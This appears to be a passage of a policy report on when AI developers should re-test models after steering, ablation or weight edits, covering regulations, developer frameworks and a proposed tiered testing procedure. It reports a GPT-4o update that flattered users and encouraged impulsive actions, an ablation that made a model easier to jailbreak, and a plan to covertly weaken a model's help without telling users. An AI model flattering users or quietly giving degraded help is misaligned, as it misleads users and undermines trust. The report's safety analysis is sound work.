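The second condition makes sense only for tests of dangerous abilities, where a lower score means a safer model. On a test that gives points for refusing harmful requests, a lower score is worse but would still meet the condition. Only the third condition can therefore cover weaker refusals, and it applies only to known differences. For example, when Goyal and Daumé removed the false-refusal direction from Llama 8B, its MMLU score barely changed but it became much easier to jailbreak. If a signatory's model changed in the same way, it could easily meet the second condition. It would fail the third only if the signatory had tested jailbreaks or already considered this kind of ablation a risk.

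Under the chapter, signatories should also allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". In the example, the signatory should allow for a larger rise in successful jailbreaks than the measured 0.6 points. This resembles a non-inferiority test, but the chapter gives no number for the margin, so two signatories with identical results could reach different conclusions.

If a model qualifies for a given risk, the signatory doesn't need external evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly update. But the signatory still has to run the full process if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds.

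### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both focus on what developers publish. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York amended its law in March 2026 and that the new version closely follows California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that California's law is already in force and that New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

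Both laws apply to "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's level for systemic risk. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, a phrase that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes from SB 53. The 10²⁶ threshold applies to models and not to modifications, so an edit that takes 8 × 10¹⁶ operations could be substantial.

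Neither law gives a measure of "substantially modified". Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they decide when they have modified a model enough to require disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists this requirement for New York, and California's law has the same one. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports, as large developers do, but not a framework.

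A developer could decide that a modification is substantial only if it involves further training. Steering vectors and ablations would then never need a report, whatever their effect on the model. Another developer could base its decision on measured changes in dangerous behaviour and detect both kinds of edit. The laws allow either approach, much as the EU lets banks decide how far a model's ranking of borrowers can change before they must seek approval. But large developers have to publish their approach, so outsiders can at least criticise a weak one.

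Both states' laws mainly address catastrophes. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Under that definition, a developer probably wouldn't need to report an edit that shifted a model's political views, but probably should report one that made the model much more willing to help with biological weapons.

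New York's law, like the EU's threshold, leaves out most companies that edit other people's models. A company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If such a company weakened a downloaded frontier model's refusals by steering it, it would probably not have to publish anything.

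## What do AI developers re-test when they change a deployed model?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise new risk evaluations mainly when a model becomes more capable. None of their safety frameworks appears to name steering, weight edits or ablation as a reason to re-test, so an edit that weakened refusals without adding abilities could reach users before the model was re-evaluated. Developers also test smaller updates, but in April 2025 OpenAI released one that had done well in testing and withdrew it within days. Very little is publicly known about internal edits to deployed products.

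### What triggers a new evaluation

All three companies have published frameworks for severe risks, such as help with weapons. The current versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Early versions set numerical triggers based on effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

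| Developer | Earlier triggers | Main triggers now |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements after initial training | A significantly more capable model, plus a report on all public models every three to six months |
| OpenAI | More than twice the effective compute, or a major advance in algorithms | A new frontier model, an unexpected jump in ability, or a change in deployment that makes earlier reports out of date |
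| Google DeepMind | Six times the effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | A new frontier model, or a later version that is materially more capable |

A steering vector takes so little computing that it would never have reached the old compute triggers. The time limits might eventually have required a re-test. Anthropic's limit was three months until October 2024, when Anthropic doubled it to six after finishing one round of tests three days late. It said that the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version includes neither the fourfold compute trigger nor the six-month limit.

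Suppose Anthropic used a steering vector to reduce sycophancy in Fable 5.2, and the vector also made the model easier to jailbreak. The edited model would be no more capable than before, so the policy would not require a separate analysis of its risks. The next regular report could be months away. Even then, Anthropic expects to analyse similar models as a group where it can justify doing so, and an edited model is very similar to its baseline, so the two might be analysed together.

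The policy treats changes to safeguards differently. Anthropic undertakes to maintain the protections described in its reports or to report noteworthy changes, and to make a "strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising the risk. A steering vector that weakened refusals could count as such a change. But the policy doesn't specify which tests to run, and Anthropic would generally disclose the change in its next regular report. The policy mentions altered weights only when an attacker or insider has modified them without permission.

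OpenAI's framework has the trigger that best fits an internal edit. OpenAI commits to a new evaluation if a significant change in how it deploys a model means its earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. Its examples are allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding significant features. A steering vector that made jailbreaks easier could also make a safeguards report inapplicable, but OpenAI would need some evidence of that side effect to know that the trigger applied.

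OpenAI (2026) still calls this framework the foundation of its approach, and used it in August on Astra, a model under development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after a few days of testing, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. All three frameworks are designed to catch sudden gains in ability like this one.

Google DeepMind aims to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". The September 2025 version of its framework called for another risk assessment if a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The company restructured the framework's risk management section in April 2026. According to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability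 to outsiders.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to reassess a model when its tendencies materially change. This trigger suits internal edits better than one based on capabilities.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This makes what counts as a new model more important at Anthropic, because a developer can still improve its released models during such a pause, including through internal edits.

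### Names, snapshots and weights

Before deciding what to re-test, a developer or customer has to know which version of the model the old results describe. OpenAI has offered GPT-4o to other companies' software under several names. The name gpt-4o-2024-08-06 referred to a dated snapshot, or fixed version. The name gpt-4o was an alias that OpenAI could point to a newer snapshot, and chatgpt-4o-latest followed whichever version ChatGPT was using. A customer who tested an alias could therefore end up using a different model from the one tested.

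Calling a dated snapshot avoids this problem as long as the developer changes nothing else that runs with the weights. Adding a steering hook to the server would change the model's answers without changing the snapshot's date.

Product names don't reliably show whether two models have the same weights. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, released in November 2026, share one model and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos through programmes that verify their work in biomedical research or cybersecurity.

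Requests sent under one model name can also go to two different sets of weights. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic's apps passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic blocked flagged requests from customers' own software by default, but let those customers choose the same fallback.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic tests Mythos to find out what those weights can do and Fable to find out what ordinary users will get. On hacking tests, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Fable 5, whose classifiers kept handing the work to Opus 4.8, so that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 scored about the same. If someone steered the underlying model, any change in hacking ability might show up in tests of Mythos but not in tests of Fable.

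Instructions outside the weights also affect how a model behaves. In testing, the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic largely fixed this by updating the claude.ai system prompt, the instructions the model receives at the start of each conversation there. A company using the model in its own software with its own instructions would not have received that fix.

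### How system cards reuse earlier results

Developers rarely evaluate a new version from scratch. They use at least three kinds of shortcut in their system cards, the reports they publish with each major model.

Developers can rely on a stronger model's result. Anthropic has to judge whether each model could replace its researchers. For Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, it based this judgement on a limit "inherited from a more capable prior model". If the stronger model couldn't do the researchers' jobs, the weaker ones presumably couldn't either. Mythos 5 was stronger than anything before it, so Anthropic had to make a new assessment. In July, Anthropic again used an earlier result, this time for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. But Anthropic also had to check that Opus 5 showed no new worrying behaviour,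 because a weaker model isn't necessarily better behaved.

The same reasoning could apply to part of the evaluation of an internal edit. If an edited model scores no higher than its baseline on tests of dangerous abilities, the developer has some reason to keep the earlier conclusion about what the model can do. Those scores don't justify keeping the earlier conclusion about what it will refuse, as Goyal and Daumé's ablation of Llama 8B showed.

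A second shortcut, which even a full evaluation can include, is to test a different version of the same model and apply some of the results to the final one. For Mythos 5, experts in biology and chemistry mostly worked with an earlier, "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards against harmful requests. Anthropic did not directly compare the two versions' performance but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

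Helpful-only results also help a developer decide what to re-test after an edit that weakens refusals. They already estimate how much help a user could get if the model never refused, so such an edit might add little to that estimate while making the help much easier to obtain. Repeating the jailbreak tests would then be more urgent than repeating the trials with biologists. An edit that improved reasoning, like the one to the small Qwen model, could increase the help available, so the earlier estimate might no longer hold.

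The third shortcut is an addendum, a short supplement to an existing system card. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it published *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). OpenAI repeated its baseline safety tests on the new versions, added tests on mental health and emotional reliance, and referred readers to the GPT-5 card for most of its safeguards. This amounted to a targeted re-test, though OpenAI did not call it one. OpenAI had come under pressure on both added subjects since an update to an earlier model went wrong.

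### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

That update was to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) and, three days later, in the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

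The update was a new round of training in which OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early view was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased it further because people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

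Before such an update, OpenAI normally tested the model, and its checks included automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests aimed mainly at serious harm, and conversations with experienced testers. It also ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version.

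Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for it. Despite the testers' impressions, OpenAI released the update because the numbers were favourable and users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

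By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results were good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be small.

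The episode shows a weakness in testing that would apply equally to an internal edit. A tester who chose tests based on the update's stated aims would have checked memory, feedback and recent knowledge, and would have missed sycophancy, the behaviour that changed most. The A/B test did cover sycophancy, but agreeable replies counted as successes. Because OpenAI retrained the model, the episode is not evidence of how often a steering vector or a weight edit makes a model sycophantic.

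Testing the changes separately didn't help either. OpenAI took a day to restore the previous version, even though it was ready to use. Switching off a steering hook could be faster, but a developer relying on this would need to have practised it on the live service.

### Internal edits served to the public

The clearest case of a developer serving an internally edited model to the public is a demonstration from May 2024, when Anthropic let website visitors talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with an amplified feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge in nearly every conversation. When a user asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), Anthropic stressed that it had altered the model's activations and had not used a special prompt or further training.

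In the research behind the demonstration, Anthropic held a feature at a chosen value instead of adding a constant vector:

h′ = h + (c − f)d

Here f is the feature's current strength, c is the chosen strength and d is the feature's vector. With a high c, the model behaves as if every text were about the bridge. Setting c to zero removes the feature, so the same formula covers feature ablation.

Anthropic called Golden Gate Claude a research demonstration, warned that it might behave in unexpected ways and withdrew it after 24 hours. Anthropic does not appear to have published safety tests of the altered version. Five months later, it published a study of the side effects of steering the same underlying model.

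Customers have also been able to make such edits themselves. In December 2024 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, launched Ember, a service that let software developers turn features up or down in Meta's Llama models. Because customers chose the edits, neither Meta nor Goodfire could have tested every version in use.

Developers also edit models for internal tests. Anthropic suppressed Mythos 5's internal signals of being evaluated to check whether its good behaviour depended on them. In coding tasks, Anthropic also steered against the model's awareness that its work might be graded, which affected how the model communicated. These experiments help to interpret tests of the unedited model, but they don't show that Anthropic deploys the edited versions.

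The closest example of routine product use came with the release of Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic wanted to make the model less useful for building competing frontier models, such as by designing the systems that train them. The original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), describes safeguards that would limit the model's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)". PEFT trains a small number of parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. Unlike Fable's other safeguards, these would not be visible to the user.

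Of the three methods, only steering counts as an internal edit, because prompt modification changes only the model's input and PEFT requires a training run. Anthropic does not appear to have said which of the three it used on live requests, so the passage shows only that it was prepared to steer a commercial model.

Users objected that a tool should either do what they ask or tell them it won't. Anthropic estimated that about 0.03% of traffic would be affected, according to Fortune (2026), and at first defended the restriction. It then apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement that Willison reproduces, and said flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead.

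The change also made the safeguard easier to evaluate, because Opus 4.8 was a released model with its own test results. A version of Fable 5 that Anthropic had deliberately weakened would have needed separate tests, including tests of what happened when the classifier flagged an innocent request by mistake. An engineer whose request the classifier wrongly flagged might have received subtly worse code and had no reason to check it.

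Two days after the release, Anthropic updated the system card to describe the new safeguard. The card's changelog also records the removal of a footnote about the alignment of models running with the old safeguard, but lists no new test results for its replacement. The product was still called Fable 5.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out a further problem with the original plan. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave, asks Claude to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. The hidden safeguard plausibly made the system as a whole give weaker help without disclosing it. A test showing that the model itself was honest about its efforts would not have applied to replies that Anthropic had covertly weakened.

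Outsiders would have struggled to detect such an edit with ordinary tests. If it affected 0.03% of requests, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about one affected request on average, and would have a 41% chance of containing none. Outsiders would have had a far better chance if they had tested requests about building frontier models, but they would have needed to suspect already that the edit affected those requests.

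Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have said whether it steers or ablates features in the models it serves. That could mean they don't, or that they don't consider it worth disclosing. Customers would usually have to rely on the developer to tell them about such edits.

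## Which rule should decide how much to re-test after an edit?

A developer should base the amount of re-testing on what an edit measurably changes and how much harm a mistake could do. The developer should also require every edit to pass the same few tests, and compare the edited model with the last fully evaluated version. Treating every edit as a new model would be more thorough but too slow for urgent fixes. Relying only on routine checks would have let through several of the harmful edits described earlier. Approving types of edit in advance works for edits that a developer makes often, as long as each one still has to pass its tests.

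### Every edit as a new model

The best argument for this rule is that developers are bad at predicting what an edit will affect. Ong and colleagues found that comparing a steering vector's direction with those of other vectors, which researchers often do to predict its side effects, explained at most 23% of the variation in those effects. Developers who choose their own tests also have a reason to choose few. A rule without exceptions removes that choice and keeps the open-ended red-teaming that a targeted re-test leaves out.

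The nearest published defence of full revalidation after every edit is *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for organisations that run AI agents on other companies' models. When the provider releases a new model version, the organisation must suspend the agent, discard its record of the agent's normal behaviour and validate the agent again. Agents in the top two tiers get no waivers. The framework requires revalidation because a monitor built around the old version may raise false alarms about the new one or miss real problems. An internal edit can cause the same monitoring errors, but the paper discusses new releases, so applying its rule to every edit is an extrapolation.

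In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg consider a milder version for companies that modify general-purpose models. Every round of fine-tuning would count as substantial unless thorough tests showed that the model's risks were materially unchanged. They think this fits the logic of the EU's AI Act but prefer another approach, partly because many companies couldn't run the tests.

Delay is also a safety problem. EU banks kept using models with known faults while they waited for approval of the replacements. Full revalidation can also repeat the gaps in a developer's existing tests. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so repeating the whole process would not have tested for it.

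### Edits as configuration

On this view, adding a steering vector is like changing a system prompt. It's quick and reversible, and developers do it often, so they should run the same automated tests after every edit and release the edited model if it passes. Developers will actually run tests that take little effort, and fixes will reach users sooner.

No one appears to have defended exactly this rule for internal edits, but parts of it have support. Pacchiardi and colleagues list steering, better prompts and access to tools among techniques that don't directly modify the underlying model. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies that use AI, recommends continuous regression testing, in which a tester repeats fixed prompts to see whether the answers have got worse. In its example, a travel assistant is instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After the provider quietly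 updates the model, the assistant sometimes ignores the instruction without an error message.

Hacker and Holweg also discuss a presumption that small modifications are insubstantial, which they think underlies the European Commission's compute threshold. They accept that the presumption is simple but call it technically incorrect, because even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly.

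Steering can do so too. The "self-awareness" vector made Qwen 14B far more willing to help with harmful requests but barely changed its general knowledge score. The routine set should include harmful requests and jailbreaks, but a fixed set still can't contain the questions that a particular edit makes relevant, such as other facts about the person whose job title the developer has just corrected.

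### Measured effect and stakes

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update reopens only the parts of an evaluation whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. How much to re-test should depend on the stakes, how opaque the change is and how broad a claim the evaluation supports. By that standard, steering needs a lot of re-testing, because its effects are hard to trace and a general assistant's evaluation supports very broad claims.

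*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar position on robots. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while changes to core behaviour or physical authority may call for re-evaluating the system. It also warns against releasing an update just because the average score has improved.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, turn the idea into three triggers for hosted models.

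| What the developer finds or does | What must follow |
|---|---|
| A large shift in ability or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Full re-evaluation |
| A measurable drift in behaviour across a large set of prompts | Updated documentation |
| A change to a component such as the system prompt or a classifier | A logged disclosure within a fixed period |

They offer numerical thresholds only as illustrations. Their list of components doesn't mention steering vectors, but a steering hook would fit on it, so users would learn about the hook even if the measurements showed no change.

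Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare models' scores for broad abilities, because general-purpose models are defined by the range of tasks they can do. They acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and so its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same, but they leave that to future work. This is a serious gap for internal edits, because comparing abilities would miss an edit like the ablation that made Llama 8B easier to jailbreak.

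Even a good set of measurements misses risks nobody thought to test for. To address this, Hacker and Holweg propose combining the compute threshold with consequence scanning, a structured review of what could go wrong. If the review finds major risks, the company would take on a provider's duties however little compute it used. They borrow the method from engineering, where teams rank possible failures by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection.

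A developer can apply the same idea to internal edits by deciding in advance that some edits will trigger re-testing. Any edit meant to change refusals, honesty, bias or safeguards would get a set of attack tests, whatever the first measurements showed. Every other steering vector and ablation should get the same tests, because the name of a trait is a poor guide to how its vector affects refusals.

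Abraham and Bucknall warn that developers may optimise for a fixed set of reference tests while the model's behaviour drifts in areas the tests don't cover. Changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them private, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

Hacker and Holweg would treat a modification as insubstantial if it reduces several risks and worsens only one, provided the reduced risks matter most for the system's purpose. This part of their proposal works poorly for internal edits, because a general assistant has no single purpose and less bias doesn't make up for more help with weapons.

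### Approval in advance

The FDA's change plans and the AI Act's exemption for planned changes both follow this rule. Applying it to steering vectors is again a reconstruction. The rule's main advantage is that the developer sets the pass marks before seeing any results and before there is time pressure. Reviewers also examine the method once instead of for every edit.

The main reason for doubt, given by Pacchiardi and colleagues, is that nobody can yet guarantee in advance how far a modification will change a model. This is a strong objection to releasing a whole class of edits untested. It is a much weaker objection to a plan like the FDA's, which reduces the number of approvals needed but still requires every change to pass its tests before release.

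The plan's scope is harder to get right. CERRE points out that companies can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment of a high-risk system, which affects who has to reassess it later. An AI developer could likewise write a plan that covers almost any edit. A sensible restriction would be to approve a class of edits only after testing several examples on the same model, and to exclude any edit that differs from those examples in purpose, layer or strength.

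### The rules on five cases

| Edit | Treat as a new model | Routine checks | Measured effect and stakes | Approval in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting one outdated fact | Full evaluation to change one answer | Miss errors in related facts | Tests related facts, and more if errors are dangerous | Good fit, with a cap on the number of edits |
| A warmer tone for all users | Thorough, but repeats any gaps in the tests | Could miss flattery | Broad tests, because everyone is affected | Only after experience with similar edits |
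| Removing a feature linked to bias | Thorough but slow | Could miss bias against other groups | Tests several kinds of bias, and jailbreaks | Poor fit if each feature behaves differently |
| An urgent edit to stop harm | The harm continues during testing | Fast, with side effects largely unknown | Quick tests, then provisional release | Fast if the plan already covers the edit |
| Fifty small edits in three months | About four years of testing | Miss gradual damage | Works with a fixed baseline | Works with a limit on total change |

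Suppose a developer edits a model because it still names a former prime minister as the current one. The developer can postpone the weapons tests but needs to ask the edited model about the politician's other jobs, birthplace and party, because edits often corrupt other facts about the same subject. If the outdated fact is the maximum dose of a medicine, the same kind of edit needs many more test questions and a pharmacist's review. For either fact, the developer could instead store the correction as text and add it to relevant prompts.

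A warmer tone affects every conversation, even if the change sounds harmless. OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. At that scale, a tone that led to a harmful reply for one user in 10,000 each week would affect 50,000 people. One lesson OpenAI drew from the update was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". None of the steering experiments described earlier tested warmth, though vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made models more willing to help with harmful requests. The developer should test whether the model agrees with false claims, what advice it gives in emotional conversations and whether it resists jailbreaks.

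Editing the bias feature could reduce the bias a developer measured but change another. Anthropic found that steering a feature about gender bias also changed age bias. A bias test can also go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to make investment decisions about start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, the one model still available under the same name favoured founders from elite universities about four-fifths as much as before. Facchini didn't study feature ablation, but the finding supports repeating a bias audit when the model changes instead of on a fixed date. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, but a company could edit the model long before the year ends.

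The edit may also seem to work for the wrong reason. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a vector that appeared to correct a model's reasoning about whether one statement contradicts another. A control test showed that the vector had only switched the model from always giving one answer to always giving the other. Suppose a bias test has 100 questions, and "not enough information" is correct for 80. An edit that made the model always give that answer would score 80% and never express a stereotype, but the model would get the other 20 questions wrong, where the text does contain the answer. The developer should score those 20 separately.

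### Urgent fixes and rollback

Suppose a model has started telling some users to stop taking prescribed medicine, and gives 200 such replies a day. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, or about 28 calendar days. If the developer waits that long to release a fix, the model will give about 5,600 of these replies. If the developer instead releases an edit after one day, and it stops 90% of them, the total over the same period falls to about 740. Releasing early is worse if the edit causes more than 180 equally harmful replies a day elsewhere, so the developer should run at least a few hours of tests first.

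Provisional use with limits addresses the problem of delay, and the Federal Reserve accepts it for urgently needed bank models. An AI developer could apply the edit only to medical conversations, tell business customers about it and set an expiry date. Without an expiry date, a temporary fix can easily become permanent and never be fully tested.

Medical device rules are more permissive. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the FDA said in a draft on software changes that updates made only to strengthen cybersecurity typically wouldn't need a new application if they didn't affect other aspects of the device. That condition is hard to meet with steering, because side effects are common.

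Urgent edits can also greatly reduce a model's general ability. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) compared ways to keep models honest. On Llama 3.1 8B, which started with an MMLU score of 65.8, the paper's weight edit lowered the score by 8.4 points, steering lowered it by 8.3, and simply instructing the model to be honest lowered it by 1.1. A developer in a hurry should therefore try an instruction first, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt. But a stronger fix can pass an ability check. Among settings that kept MMLU within two points of the unedited model, the weight edit still beat the alternatives on average across five models.

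Easy rollback is a weak reason to test less. Switching off a steering vector can limit how long harm lasts, but it can't reverse what users have already done on the model's advice. Someone who stopped taking a medicine on Friday because of that advice may be ill by the time the developer restores the old version on Monday. If the edit was an urgent fix, rolling it back also brings back the original problem, so the developer needs another fallback, such as blocking the topic or sending requests about it to an older, tested model.

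Returning to the baseline usually needs less testing than a new edit. In its draft, the FDA took a similar view of software changes that only restore a device to its most recently cleared version. But an AI developer also has to restore the rest of the system, or test the restored model with the current system. For example, a classifier adjusted for the edited model's replies may work less well on the old model's.

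### Fifty small edits

Evaluating fifty edits one after another, at 20 business days each, would take 1,000 business days, or about four years. Testing them in batches would be faster, but most would then reach users late.

Checking each version only against the one before it is cheap but can hide a large total change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the request to a person. It treats these differences as requests to inspect, since some may be improvements. Suppose each of the fifty edits changes the outcome for 0.2% of requests. If D(a, b) is the share that differs between versions a and b, then

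D(0, 50) ≤ D(0, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(49, 50) = 50 × 0.2% = 10%

The final version could differ from the baseline on up to 10% of requests, or on none if later edits reversed earlier ones. The developer can only find out by comparing the two directly.

The FDA's guidance on changes to existing medical devices follows this principle. According to the law firm AGG's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, a manufacturer making several changes should assess them both separately and together, and compare the modified device with the most recently cleared version.

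Testing changes separately helps to find the cause of a problem. *AI Assurance* calls changing a model and its prompt together the riskiest kind of update, and recommends isolating each change before validating the combination. For fifty edits, the developer should test each new edit alone on the baseline, then with all the earlier ones switched on.

Later changes can also weaken earlier edits. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* built a refusal ablation into the weights of five models and then trained them further. After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), the ablation had lost 69% of its effect on average, although the training had reversed only 0.4% of the weight change. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, it had lost only 2%. Checking that an old edit is still in the weights therefore doesn't show that it still works.

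### A tiered procedure for one steering edit

This example applies these ideas to a vector that makes an assistant's tone warmer for all users. The vector is the twelfth edit since the model's last full evaluation. The numbers are illustrative and are not industry standards.

The developer records the steering vector, its strength, the layer and tokens it is applied to, and its purpose, then chooses one of three levels of testing. Someone who didn't build the vector checks the choice. If they are unsure, they pick the higher level, as EU banks must when classifying changes to their internal risk models.

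| Level | Which edits | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Edits in an approved class, with low stakes and few users affected | A screen and a fixed set of jailbreaks |
| Targeted | All other edits, including any that reach most users or concern refusals, honesty, bias or safeguards | The same, plus tests chosen for the edit |
| Full | Edits that add a dangerous ability, affect several unrelated behaviours or reach the limit on accumulated edits | Full revalidation |

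The tone edit needs targeted testing because it reaches everyone.

In the screening step, the developer runs the baseline (twice, to measure ordinary variation) and the edited model on 20,000 varied prompts and compares the probabilities they give to the first 20 tokens of each reply. Testers then read the 300 pairs of replies that differ most. In several, the edited model comforts a user who describes chest pain but doesn't tell them to call an ambulance, so the testers add a test for urgent medical advice. The developer also runs 20 tests chosen at random from the rest of the full evaluation and finds no significant changes after correcting for multiple testing. Two or more would have required full revalidation.

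The developer runs the targeted tests with the eleven earlier edits switched on and compares every result with the baseline. The developer plans two attempts, each with fresh prompts, to allow for one revision of the edit. Each attempt uses a one-sided 97.5% confidence limit, which keeps the overall chance of wrongly passing a bad edit on any one test to about 5%. The table shows the unfavourable end of each confidence interval.

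| Test | Prompts | Limit | Full strength | Half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers who prefer the new tone | 1,000 | At least 55% | 68% | 59% |
| Rise in compliance under jailbreaks | 5,000 | 1 point | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rise in agreement with users' false claims | 3,000 | 2 points | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Rise in missed urgent medical advice | 2,000 | 1 point | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fall in knowledge and coding scores | 5,000 | 2 points | 1.2 | 0.9 |

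At full strength, the edit fails the limit on agreeing with false claims. The model agreed on 165 prompts where the baseline hadn't and stopped agreeing on 75 where it had, a net rise of 3 percentage points with an upper confidence limit of 4. Users' liking for the new tone can't make up for this. The developer halves the strength. Because side effects don't always shrink in proportion to strength, the developer then repeats all the tests on new prompts, and this version passes.

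If the half-strength version had failed too, the developer would have dropped the edit. Full revalidation is for edits whose effects are too broad or too serious for targeted tests, and it shouldn't be used to give a second chance to an edit that has already failed a safety limit.

The edited model first runs in the background on real requests, without showing its replies to users. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* recommends this kind of shadow phase. The developer then releases the edit to 1% of users for a week, to 10% for another week and finally to everyone.

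During the first week of monitoring, reviewers check 2,000 conversations a day from users with the new tone and 2,000 from users without it. If the model agrees without good reason in 4% of conversations with the old tone, seven days of samples give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4.7%, assuming the conversations are independent. Reviewers score the replies rather than rely on thumbs-up ratings, because users can reward flattery.

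If the sample shows a rise of more than 2 points, or the developer traces even one serious incident to the edit, the developer switches off the vector within an hour. They also search the logs for other affected users and warn them where possible, since rollback alone won't help them. After the full release, the developer repeats a fixed set of tests every month and adds a fresh set, as *RADE* recommends for each update.

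**Each edit should be compared with the baseline.** Suppose a thirteenth edit, which makes replies shorter, raises harmful compliance on 5,000 new jailbreak prompts by 0.6 points over the twelfth version, with an upper bound of 0.9. It would pass if compared only with that version. But compliance is now 0.8 points above the baseline, with an upper bound of about 1.2, so the edit fails. The developer can revise it or remove an earlier edit that uses up part of the allowed increase.

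The developer fully revalidates the model after 20 edits or six months, whichever comes first, even if every edit has passed. The edited version becomes the new baseline only after this revalidation. Harmful compliance could still rise by almost a percentage point from one baseline to the next, so the developer also sets an absolute ceiling, such as 5% compliance under jailbreaks, that no later baseline may exceed.
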